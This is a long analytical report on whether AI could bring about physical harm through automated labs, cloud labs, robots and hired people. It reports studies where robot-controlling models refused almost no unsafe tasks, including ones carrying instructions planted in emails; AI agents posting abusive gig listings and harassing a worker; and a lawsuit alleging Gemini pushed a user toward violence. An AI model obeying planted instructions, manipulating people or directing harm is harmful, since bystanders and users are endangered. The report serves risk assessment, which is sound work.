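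It is also unclear how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. Before the fourth round, the team gave it internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper describing Jewett's recipe. At about the same time, staff improved the cell extract and the DNA that encodes the protein. Results then improved sharply, which Smith and colleagues attribute to the combination of changes. The recipes may not suit other proteins. When the team tried one on twelve others, six appeared in quantities large enough to see with a standard laboratory test.

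Only two of the 480 plates had a serious design error, but the team had asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because an automatic check rejected some. One error got through because of a unit conversion mistake. The robots filled every well on that plate with only sugars, so no protein could form. A technician mixing the plate by hand might have questioned the recipe.

Automation therefore removes failures caused by unskilled hands but not those caused by bad plans. Perfect machines would not have helped the 31 people in Active Site's AI group whose cloning plans could not have worked.

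### Work that machines still do badly

Most scientists have seen little of this. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that includes a survey of 637 scientists. Of these, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

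A laboratory's backlog can grow even while its experiments speed up. Suppose a group has ten ideas a month and tests all ten. If AI triples its ideas to 30 and automation doubles its tests to 20, the backlog grows by ten a month, although the laboratory is working twice as fast. The survey is better evidence that AI has sped up thinking more than experiments, and that bench work now limits more of what these groups do.

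James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and can run only limited kinds of experiment, "mostly some chemistry", and that work with animals is much harder. His description is too narrow, since AutoDNA and the Ginkgo project both automated biology, but both worked with small volumes of liquid in standard containers and got results that an instrument could read. Automation has achieved much less with irregular or living material that has to be held.

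Nautilus gives the example of Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of mice hundreds of times. Just fixing an anaesthetised mouse in a frame can take a beginner half an hour. The surgeon then finds the right spot from landmarks on the skull, which differ from mouse to mouse. Chahyadinata struggles to explain to students how she adjusts for these differences, because much of this tacit knowledge depends on how the skull looks and feels.

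Manufacturers have automated only a few hundred of the 8,000 to 10,000 distinct scientific instruments, according to an estimate cited in Nautilus. Michelle Lee, who runs the robotics start-up Medra, says an automated centrifuge (a machine that spins samples to separate them) costs $80,000 and an ordinary one $2,000. She would rather build one robot that can use the cheap instruments people already own.

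Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called Lee's plan to use humanoids within three years "science fiction", saying that nobody understands how to reproduce human dexterity. She then told Nautilus that full dexterity would take five to ten years. *AutoBio* (Lan et al., 2026) tested leading robot models on simulated biology tasks and found significant gaps in precise handling and in following instructions.

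The best recent evidence for Lee's position comes from the company Physical Intelligence. The roboticist Benjie Holson chose a set of household tasks he thought were beyond existing methods, such as spreading peanut butter and turning a key, and expected some to take a year or longer. The company reported completing them within three months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Spreading peanut butter is less delicate than surgery, but it does require control of force, so Holson's failed prediction counts against confident claims that machines cannot do bench craft without a sense of touch.

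Even standard laboratory robots present some difficulties. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a robotic workstation. The final version of the software always produced instructions that loaded correctly for four of five test experiments, but the physical robot fully carried out only two. A person also reviews the instructions before the robot starts.

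### Renting a laboratory

Few outsiders can use such machines through a cloud lab, although in theory anyone could. Kasat writes that a small team could rent a whole automated system for a weekend. Claims that there are dozens or even a hundred cloud labs are greatly exaggerated. RAND researchers identified 15 cloud lab organisations worldwide, but most appear to be private platforms that outside scientists cannot use. Only a handful of companies sell access, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab and Ginkgo. A third, Strateos, has been moving towards installing its software in clients' own buildings.

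*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) reports that the first cloud labs appeared in the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. Carnegie Mellon University opened the first university cloud lab in 2024, in partnership with Emerald. The lab can run more than 100 experiments at once, according to *Is your lab up next for automation?* (Rock-Torcivia, 2025).

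Each of these laboratories has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff usually help customers adapt procedures to the available instruments. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. The effort and expense are worthwhile when a customer wants to test thousands of variations, as OpenAI did, but rarely for a procedure that will be run only once. Much of the laboratory work that worries biosecurity analysts is closer to the second case, because it involves many different operations, each done a few times and adjusted along the way.

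Screening is another obstacle. Cloud labs' main safeguards resemble those of companies that make DNA to order, which check who the customer is and whether the order contains anything hazardous. A cloud lab can also review the procedure and ask what it is for. Most customers need help getting started, so the lab can ask these questions in ordinary conversation.

Brockmann and colleagues, who work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, are less reassured. They say that young biotechnology companies often know little about export controls (the rules on sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad) and may not yet have staff to handle them. They think the limited screening now in place might not stop a determined customer who hid their identity and aims. But they expect that renting laboratory services would usually help with only certain steps of a weapons programme.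 They recommend that governments seek out cloud labs and give them clearer guidance.

### Whether the need for people disappears or moves

So far automation has mostly changed what people are needed for. In Shanghai and Boston, machines supplied much of the bench skill and software supplied some of the judgement, but institutions still owned the labs and decided who could use them.

Automation reduces the number of people per experiment. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and disposable supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous lab. The 580 plates over six months come to about three a day, which a few people could load. But these few relied on many others. Of the paper's 52 authors, 46 worked at Ginkgo, including people who had built and programmed the laboratory. Not all of them were needed in the room, and a second project could reuse much of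 what they made, though an outsider starting from nothing could not.

A malicious user who lacks bench skills could rent a laboratory, but the provider's staff would see the request before any work began. No provider would be involved if the user mixed the same materials at home. Renting is therefore attractive only to someone whose lack of skill is a bigger problem than the risk of discovery, and better screening reduces the number of such people by raising that risk.

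The position of an AI system acting alone is less clear. Bench work was hard to hand to someone who didn't know its purpose, because the worker had to judge the result. In an automated laboratory, instruments read the result and software interprets it. The technician who refills a bottle need not know which experiment will use it, and probably handles materials for several clients. Automation could make some bench work as easy to hand to an uninformed person as receiving a parcel. The engineer who adapts the procedure and the manager who approves the client see far more of the purpose, so whether the project gets past them matters most.

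That check works only when somebody else owns the laboratory. A simple robot for dispensing liquids can cost as little as $16,000, and free software can control some models. Owners do not need a provider's approval, but they must know enough biology to choose the work and enough engineering to fix the robot when it fails. Better AI advice could reduce the biology they need to know. If Michelle Lee succeeds in building a robot that uses ordinary instruments, it could also reduce the engineering, because owners would not have to rebuild the laboratory around it. Biosecurity would then depend more on the suppliers of robots and materials, and less on the few laboratory providers that can turn a customer away.

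Even a private laboratory of this kind would need someone to unpack deliveries, remove used plates and replace worn parts. AutoDNA's agents could schedule 25 instruments for nearly a week, but none of them could fetch supplies from the loading dock.

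## Can general-purpose robots carry, install and collect?

Fetching supplies from a loading dock is a job for a general-purpose robot, one built to do many tasks in places that nobody has prepared for it. AutoDNA's engineers could position every instrument to suit a robotic arm, but nobody can prepare a courier's route, a stranger's server room or a front door in that way.

### Fourteen tasks and their ratings

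Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, rated how well robots could do 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape. They counted only robots that work without a script or a person steering them, which excludes most industrial robots. They reviewed demonstrations, papers and commercial use rather than testing robots themselves, and judged reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether a robot still works with unfamiliar objects and places.

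| Rating | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled places | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
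| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and to the required standard | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; manoeuvring underwater |

The cable task comes close to installing a server, and food delivery is a form of transport. No task matches receiving a parcel.

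Rivière and Denain conclude that robots do well where people control the surroundings or where small errors do no harm. A robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. The machines in production use are specialised. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that picks goods in a zone without people, so its success is weak evidence about what a general-purpose robot could do in an ordinary building. Few of the surveyed demonstrations tested robots in new places. The ratings date from February 2026 and rest on the two researchers' judgement, often of footage that companies chose to release.

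### Transport

Starship's robots deliver meals for Uber Eats, which had used wheeled robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years when Rivière and Denain wrote. The robots travel at about 7 km/h and are reliable but sometimes get stuck, occasionally in the middle of a road. Drones from Wing and Zipline fly over traffic to deliver in a few American cities. All these services cover small zones. Lee was surprised that Starship's robots had not spread everywhere. Their record suggests that a machine can do its job for years and still be unavailable in most places.

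Waymo has far more customers. *Technical Performance*, in Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that Waymo's robotaxis made about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities in 2025. In China, Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides, 175% more than the year before. But these services mostly run in places with good weather, and remote operators stand ready to take over when a car needs help.

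Someone who wants a robot vehicle to carry a crate must live inside a service area and use a company that keeps records and can refuse the job. These conditions limit a harm pathway more than the vehicle's driving ability does. The vehicle also stops at the kerb, and robots are much less proven at carrying things from there to a room upstairs. Aethon's hospital robots travel between floors at under 3 km/h. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics has carried a rubbish bag out of a building by lift, about ten times more slowly than a person would. Loki says its robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, although people had to steer them remotely through many unusual situations. Several research robots have opened doors, but there is little evidence that they could do so in buildings they had never entered.

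Battery life is another limit. Four-legged robots can handle slopes and rough ground, but even the best run for two hours at most. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on that terrain.

A newer test, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), connected one general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to eight real robots, including single arms, wheeled robots with arms and a humanoid. The model had no training on these robots and saw no demonstrations, though people wrote notes for it about the equipment. Trials normally lasted up to an hour, and an operator held an emergency stop. A wheeled robot succeeded in 9 of 23 trials that required it to navigate and search. Getting a model to drive an unfamiliar robot at all is new, but that success rate is too low for courier work.

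### The half-marathon and the humanoid market

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) gives the human record as 56 minutes and 42 seconds. The winning robot in 2025 took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 21 entrants finished that year.

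Organisers and teams gave the robots a lot of help. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) notes that the winner followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. In the final sprint Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and staff had to adjust it before it could finish. BGR reports that teams could pick up fallen robots.

Xinhua's *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026) says that close to 40% of the robots navigated without help. The rules multiplied the other robots' times by 1.2. Another Honor robot, followed by an operator in a golf cart, crossed the line before Lightning but did not take the title. The race is good evidence that humanoids' motors, joints and balance improved greatly within a year. It doesn't show that one could walk into an unfamiliar building, climb the stairs and find the right door, because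 the course removed most of those difficulties.

Humanoid robots are now cheap enough for many people to buy one. The market research firm IDC counted around 18,000 shipped in 2025, six times the previous year's number, for revenue of about $440 million (CGTN, 2026), or some $24,000 each. Rivière and Denain give prices of $13,500 for Unitree's G1, $20,000 for 1X's Neo and $130,000 for Figure's latest model.

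Estimates of 2026 humanoid robot shipments disagree partly about robots made outside China. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites an IDC figure of more than 19,000 Chinese robots in the first half of the year, which implies about 24,400 worldwide. An earlier report, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), gives a world total of about 19,100. The two counts of Chinese robots are close, but the first report's figures imply over 5,000 robots from other countries and the second's imply fewer than 600.

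Few humanoid robots do physical jobs. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturing accounted for 13% of shipments and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 of 22,000 robots.

Figures for the time between failures are much scarcer than prices, and studies seldom report how often a person had to step in. The best available substitute comes from DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. That is about five failures in a day on a single repetitive task. The Astra team's robots did worse on more varied work. One robot's torso overheated and ended both of its attempts to collect flowers, and another's finger joint reached 62 °C, which interrupted the trial.

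### Installation

Connecting cables is the hardest part of installing a server for robots. A recent system inserted four types of rigid plug with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each. Flexible cables are difficult because they twist and sag. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids attach connectors on flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability, at human speed. That would be impressive, but it is the company's own claim about one job in its own factory. No robot in the survey had attempted Rivière and Denain's task of connecting three types of cable inside a cramped computer case so that the machine would start.

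Across three robots, GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, a task that needs precise contact. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials at picking up rigid objects and putting them down. On one arm, two of the three plug attempts ended in a collision fault that the model could not recover from.

These tasks are difficult partly because a robot's cameras can't always see the work. When a one-armed robot held a flower above a vase, its wrist camera could not see the vase's mouth, and the flower ended up on the table beside it. A two-armed robot solved the problem by moving its free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, which nobody had shown the model how to do. A socket on the back of a server in a crowded rack is similarly hard to see, and there is less room for a second arm.

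Physical Intelligence's success with Holson's household tasks also looks weaker on closer reading. Its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average, with up to nine hours of training data for most tasks. In the demonstration with a key, the robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which Rivière and Denain take as a sign that the company had trained it on those particular locks.

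Experts also did some of the work behind Astra's successes. Using a pair of dexterous hands, the model failed to grasp a toy in all three of its first attempts. After people wrote it a set of ready-made grips, it succeeded in three out of three. A malicious user would need someone who could write such grips, or a model that could manage without them. But on another robot, Astra wrote its own guide to the machine from the manufacturer's documents and some cautious tests of the controls, so an expert may not always be needed.

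For now, a robot might carry a server into a room or press its power button if the route were easy to follow and the button easy to reach. A person would have to fit the rails and connect the cables.

### Receiving deliveries

Receiving a parcel takes little dexterity, but somebody has to reach the door in time, recognise the right box, satisfy the courier and bring the box inside. Butter-Bench, a test described by DIGITIMES, covers part of this job. A robot leaves its charging dock, goes to a pile of packages by the exit, and works out which one probably contains butter from clues such as a refrigeration label. It then has to find a user who has moved, deliver the butter, confirm receipt and return to the dock. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, scored around 40%, while people scored 95%. Both models date from 2025, so today's would probably do better.

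Handling the box is easier. Figure released an uncut video of one of its humanoids sorting packages for an hour, with over 95% accuracy and at about a quarter of a human worker's speed. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan have moved a pharmacy project in China from a trial to daily operation. A pharmacy can arrange its shelves to suit a robot, which a householder or an office landlord is less likely to do.

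Robots have more trouble with doors and with people who are waiting. The Astra team also built a simulated flat in which time kept passing while the model worked out its next move. In one run, the robot held a refrigerator open with one arm, but the door blocked its other arm. When it let go to reach inside, the door swung shut. A robot trying to hold a front door while taking in a parcel could have the same problem. On the team's real humanoid, the model spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single handling trial took over an hour, longer than most couriers would wait.

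If the courier leaves the parcel on the step, the robot only has to fetch a box, at whatever speed it can manage.

### How good are the models that control robots?

Companies usually report success rates from their own tests, and outsiders rarely check them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* attributes this partly to the expense of running a benchmark, and says it is very hard to tell which models are better than others. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* (2026) reports a new leader on one benchmark, but a ranking doesn't show whether the leader would succeed nine times in ten or one time in three.

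In the Astra team's tests on RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks, success rates depended heavily on the conditions. A version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 adapted to RoboDojo succeeded 6.9% of the time, far below the 80 to 90% that PAISI calls typical of published tests. Astra alone succeeded 15.6% of the time. When Astra checked and corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed, the rate was 25.8%, rising to 54.2% when Astra could also use notes it had made from recorded demonstrations. Without π0.5, but with such notes and ten times the usual limit on movements, Astra reached 81.9%. An attempt took about 55 minutes of computing on average at the usual limit, which allows 8 to 76 seconds of movement, and more than three hours at the tenfold limit.

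Independent estimates of success rates in homes are lower still. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The article appeared in April, several months before OpenAI released Astra.

General models are getting better at controlling robots without being trained for it, which supports Cotra's expectation that progress in AI will carry over to robotics. When Anthropic tested its own models on a suite of tasks with different robot bodies, Claude Opus 4 had a composite score of 0.115 and Mythos Preview had 0.389. On a good run, a chat model could walk a robot dog slowly through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove. None could control a humanoid without separate, previously trained software to manage the body. Astra's humanoid trials also relied on existing controllers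 for balance and walking. In a later Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 could not get a robot dog to nudge a beach ball back to its starting point, which people controlling the dog by hand could do after some practice.

The speed of further progress may depend on recordings of robots at work. According to *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, Coefficient Giving's call for research, the largest models for handling objects use only about 1% of the computing power that developers spend on leading models in other fields. The main shortage appears to be data. Thousands of humanoids in shops and amusement parks could supply some of it, but recordings of robots guiding visitors would do little to train a model to fit a plug.

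### Refusal when a model has an arm

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI models controlling a robot arm would refuse a job, as a hired person can. It used three OpenAI models without special robot training, running in Codex, a program that lets a model write and run code. The models were given 36 tasks in simulation, and GPT-6 Astra then did five tasks on a real arm, once each. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation. Between 72 and 94% of the simulated runs ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did, as did all five real runs.

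Most of the missing refusals were failures to notice a danger or a trick, rather than a willingness to do harm. The percentages are consistent with one run per task. In 17 tasks, the surroundings made an innocent request dangerous, such as a request to wipe electronics with a wet cloth. In another 11, the user was also innocent, but somebody had planted instructions in material that the model had to read, such as an email. Only eight involved a user who asked for something harmful. On the real arm, the three malicious requests were for offensive drawings and writing on a whiteboard.

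Models do refuse in other tests. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave six leading models from three companies five hazardous instructions, first as text and then while the models controlled a real two-armed robot. The models refused 72% of the text requests but only 18% of the 612 trials in which they directed the position of the robot's grippers. Three of the models also controlled the robot's joints directly and refused 41% of those 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none on the robot.

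The most common reason was that the model misidentified an object and so never recognised the hazard. That doesn't explain the whole drop in refusals, because models given a list of the objects in simulation still refused far less often than in text. The tests used only five tasks, each worded one way, so the exact rates could easily change. But the drop is large enough that a developer who tests refusals only in conversation would badly overestimate how often the model refuses when it controls a robot.

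A model may be less likely to refuse a malicious user when it controls a robot arm than when it replies in a chat window. Robots and hired people differ less when the task looks ordinary, because neither a courier nor a robot has reason to refuse to carry a plain box.

Sun and Zhang's results are weaker evidence of skill. No run ended in refusal, so every run without an unsafe outcome was a failed attempt. Astra completed 26 of 36 tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 33 of 35 at its highest, so more reasoning made it more competent. However, some tasks counted as complete once the model had changed a settings file, without any movement. The physical tasks involved wiping, pouring, drawing or pressing a key within reach of an arm, and none required the robot to travel or fit a connector. Five successes in five real attempts are also weak evidence of reliability, because an arm that succeeded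 only 55% of the time would succeed in all five about once in every 20 sets of five attempts.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose that installing a server takes 50 sub-steps, such as gripping a cable or turning a screw, and that each must succeed. If each succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the job succeeds 95% of the time, and at 95% per sub-step it succeeds only 8% of the time. The roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability in warehouse picking at over 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. The difference between those two rates is small for a single pick, but over 50 sub-steps it reduces failures from about two jobs in five to one in twenty.

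A robot can make up for poor reliability by noticing failures and trying again. If it succeeds at each sub-step 90% of the time, it would complete a job of 50 sub-steps only about once in 200 jobs. If it always notices a failure and can try once more, it fails a sub-step only when both tries fail, or 1% of the time, and completes 61% of jobs. A third try raises that to 95%.

Retrying works only if the robot detects its mistakes. If it misses half of them, even with unlimited tries it gets each sub-step right about 94.7% of the time and the whole job only 7%. The Astra team saw many undetected errors in simulation. In one, the model counted a mug as hung because its handle overlapped a peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

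For retries to work reliably, the damage from a failure must also be reversible. If the robot notices every failure but one failure in ten ruins the job, because a part falls out of reach or a liquid spills, unlimited tries give a 58% chance of success. Repeating the same movement also achieves nothing if the cause of the failure persists, for example if the camera cannot see the socket. The Astra team found that successful recoveries usually came from changing the method.

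In simulation, where failed attempts have no physical consequences, ten times as many movements roughly tripled Astra's success on RoboDojo. The team found it could not raise success this way on real robots, because collisions triggered protective stops, motors overheated, and somebody had to be at the emergency stop for every extra minute.

People can fix the failures that robots cannot recover from on their own. A robot with 99% reliability per sub-step fails about once in every two 50-step jobs, so one person could look after many robots if each failure took only a few minutes to fix. Amazon's Vulcan robot already calls for a person when it cannot handle an item. Some of this help can be remote, as it is for Waymo's cars, and a capable AI system might one day provide it instead. But a remote helper cannot pick up a dropped screw that the robot cannot reach, so somebody still has to go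 into the room.

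## How reliably do hired or deceived people carry out the work?

An AI agent that cannot send a robot somewhere may still be able to pay a person to go. Krook argues that software can divide a plan into innocent errands, assuming that strangers will accept them, turn up and do them properly. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people. A lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot and a group of American fraud cases involve people with stronger motives than a one-off fee.

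### What clients asked for in February

On 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after RentAHuman opened, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 of its public listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* describes what the clients wanted and how many workers they got.

Of the listings, 204 came through the website. The other 99, or 32.7%, came through two channels meant for software, with 52 through the site's programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is hard to do by hand. But a person can use either software channel or tell an agent what to post, so the 32.7% figure is not the share of clients that were AI systems acting alone. It could also understate automation, because the data do not distinguish a program operating a web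 browser from a person. After the first week, the software channels' share fell to 24.3%.

The median offer was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of listings offered less than $10. The study's abstract gives $25 as the price of the abusive jobs, but that figure covers all the listings except two jokes that offered about a million dollars each. Most kinds of abuse were cheaper. These are advertised prices, and a client might have to pay more, or pay several people, to get the job done well.

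The researchers each labelled the listings separately and then settled their disagreements. They found six kinds of abuse:

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places, organisations or people | 12 | $10 |
| Opening accounts on other services, often in bulk | 8 | $13 |
| Buying follows and comments on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Signing up for financial services to collect referral rewards | 5 | $4 |
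| Posing as somebody else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 |

The counts add up to 35, but elsewhere the paper refers to 51 abusive listings. According to the paper, two listings belonged to two kinds, which makes the gap slightly larger. The study is therefore better evidence that these kinds of abuse existed than of how common they were.

Little of this abuse required anyone to be in a particular place. The exceptions included a request for geotagged photographs of a glacier and one to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person. Another agent, calling itself Clawdia, requested that someone meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, holding a cold soft drink.

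Mehta and Deshkumar report that 14 listings, or 8.3% of the total, required someone on site. But 14 of 303 listings is 4.6%. They may have mistakenly divided by the 168 listings that were still open, which gives 8.3%. Either way, few clients had asked for physical presence in the narrow sense of being at a stated address.

A later study used a broader definition and found a much higher share of physical jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article in El País, reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed 779 listings and found that about half needed a physical body. The site may have changed between the two studies, but the different definitions probably explain part of the gap. A client can mark a job as remote because a worker in any city could do it, even if the worker has to go outside.

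### How many places the clients filled

A client can ask for many workers in one listing, and some wanted 500 people to follow a social media account, so the 303 listings offered 12,049 places. Workers had filled 295 of these, or 2.4%. The paper's table gives the share as 0.8%, while its text states that 97.4% of listings were at least partly filled, a figure that apparently comes from dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 listings.

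A few bulk listings dominate all of these percentages, so they are of little use to a client with a single errand. The status of each listing is more useful. Clients had assigned 39 listings to someone and partly filled nine. Another 37 were marked as complete, but 35 of those had no worker on record. Going by these labels, about 50 listings, or one in six, had found at least one worker.

Applicants were plentiful. The text reports 50,953 applications and the table 29,953, but either figure means more than 100 applications for every place filled. The median listing attracted 29 applications. Clients seldom chose anyone, possibly because many of them were only trying out a new site.

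One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the work and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many clients collect free work this way, citing the 35 completed listings with no worker. But clients might also have closed those listings because they lost interest or found somebody elsewhere, and a single test cannot show which explanation is more common.

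Some of the software also gave workers faulty instructions. One automated system asked workers to phone organisations, such as a public library, and submit the answers to a web address. In at least one listing the address was 127.0.0.1, which on every computer means that computer itself. A worker who followed the instruction would have sent the answer to their own machine, and the client would probably never have received it. The researchers treat the address as a sign that a program wrote the listing without anyone checking it.

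### Profiles are not workers

RentAHuman's best-known numbers count sign-ups. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* (2026), an early Gadget Review article, reported that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reported that the claim had reached 392,000 by 11 February, but that only a fraction had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to get paid. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives 776,000 in July, and RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*.

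A profile shows only that somebody once registered, not that they live near the errand, are free that day or would take the job. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary, for example, had registered mostly out of curiosity.

The number of jobs is also easy to misread. In February, Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the home page's total of 12,049 exactly matched the number of places for workers in their 303 listings, so Semafor was probably counting places rather than advertisements. The site had claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening, which would be nearly 1,800 people for each listing.

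Eight months later, El País called the site's success symbolic. Of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's sample, 676 (87%) were labeled as posted by a human, 72 by an agent or bot, and 31 by something else. He warns that nobody can verify the labels from public data. In February the site had put the human label even on listings that came through software, so the two studies cannot show whether agents' share has risen or fallen. Alexander Liteplo, the site's founder, told El País that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, adds that some users received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

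### Seven errands

Reporters have followed a handful of physical jobs closely enough to learn how they ended. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried three jobs on RentAHuman, two of them physical. His account also appeared in Ars Technica as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), and Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* and The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarise his experience. Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes an agent called Klawfman that hired a man to release a lobster into the sea.

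| Errand | Offer | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sign in central Budapest for two hours | $70 | Done | Pérez Colomé |
| Walk in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it | €9 | Done | Pérez Colomé |
| Take beer to a convention that was running low | Not reported | Done | Semafor |
| Release a lobster and film it on the seabed | $270 | Done, but the worker complained that he had not been paid | Futurism |
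| Collect a parcel in San Francisco | $40 | Still not done after several days | Teletica |
| Deliver flowers to Anthropic's office | $110 | Worker accepted, then withdrew | Futurism |
| Put up flyers | 50 cents each | Worker came, but the flyers were not ready | The Decoder |

The list shows that strangers will sometimes do physical work for a client they have never met, even when the work makes no sense. The Porto listing gave no reason for the walk, and somebody did it for the price of a lunch. Four of the seven errands were completed, but that is not a success rate, because journalists pick jobs that are odd or have gone wrong. There were also people behind several of these clients. An artist posted the Budapest job to see how the site worked, and Futurism notes that the lobster project was not strictly automated.

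The parcel is the most surprising failure, since collecting one takes almost no skill. Landes reports that 30 people applied for the job and it still wasn't done, but doesn't explain why. A post office may ask for identification, or the client may never have chosen anyone.

The flyer job failed because of the client. Rogers was in a taxi when his contact changed the meeting place, and when he arrived he was told to come back that afternoon. Someone who runs a delivery business learns to have the goods ready, but an agent that cannot see the goods needs someone else to tell it they are there.

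Rogers dropped the flower delivery for a different reason. No agent had contacted him when he set his rate at $20 an hour or when he cut it to $5, so he started applying for jobs himself, and the flower delivery was the best-paid one he tried. Then he found out that it was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up and decided not to take part. The agent sent him ten messages within 24 hours and then wrote to his work email address. An agent can easily pester a worker, but here the messages only annoyed him and left him with a record of the whole exchange.

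He was also a salaried reporter, and somebody who needed $110 might have delivered the flowers. TV BUS's *Intenté convertirme en empleado de una IA*, an unsigned account of a second test, describes 29 visits to the writer's profile and no accepted applications. Neither test is much evidence of how well people work once hired, because in both cases the hiring mostly failed.

### A man sent to meet a truck

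The Gemini lawsuit describes a man who was much more committed and was not paid. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026 (case 5:26-cv-01849, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*). The details below are the family's allegations, not court findings.

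According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, the chatbot adopted a persona that Gavalas had not asked for and claimed to be influencing real-world events. He came to see it as his wife. By late September he was allegedly carrying out missions to "liberate" it. The Miami Herald reports that his marriage was ending at the time and that nobody was paying his mortgage.

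On 29 September Gavalas drove for about 90 minutes to a storage site near Miami airport, according to Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide*. He had knives and tactical gear with him. Gemini had allegedly told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and stage an accident that would destroy all records and witnesses, O'Brien reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (2026). Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports that the truck never appeared. Gavalas died three days later.

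BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google* reports that Google's moderation system allegedly flagged the man's account 38 times between August and October for signs of violence, self-harm or unlawful activity. The complaint claims that no person reviewed the conversations or restricted the account. Google disputes these claims.

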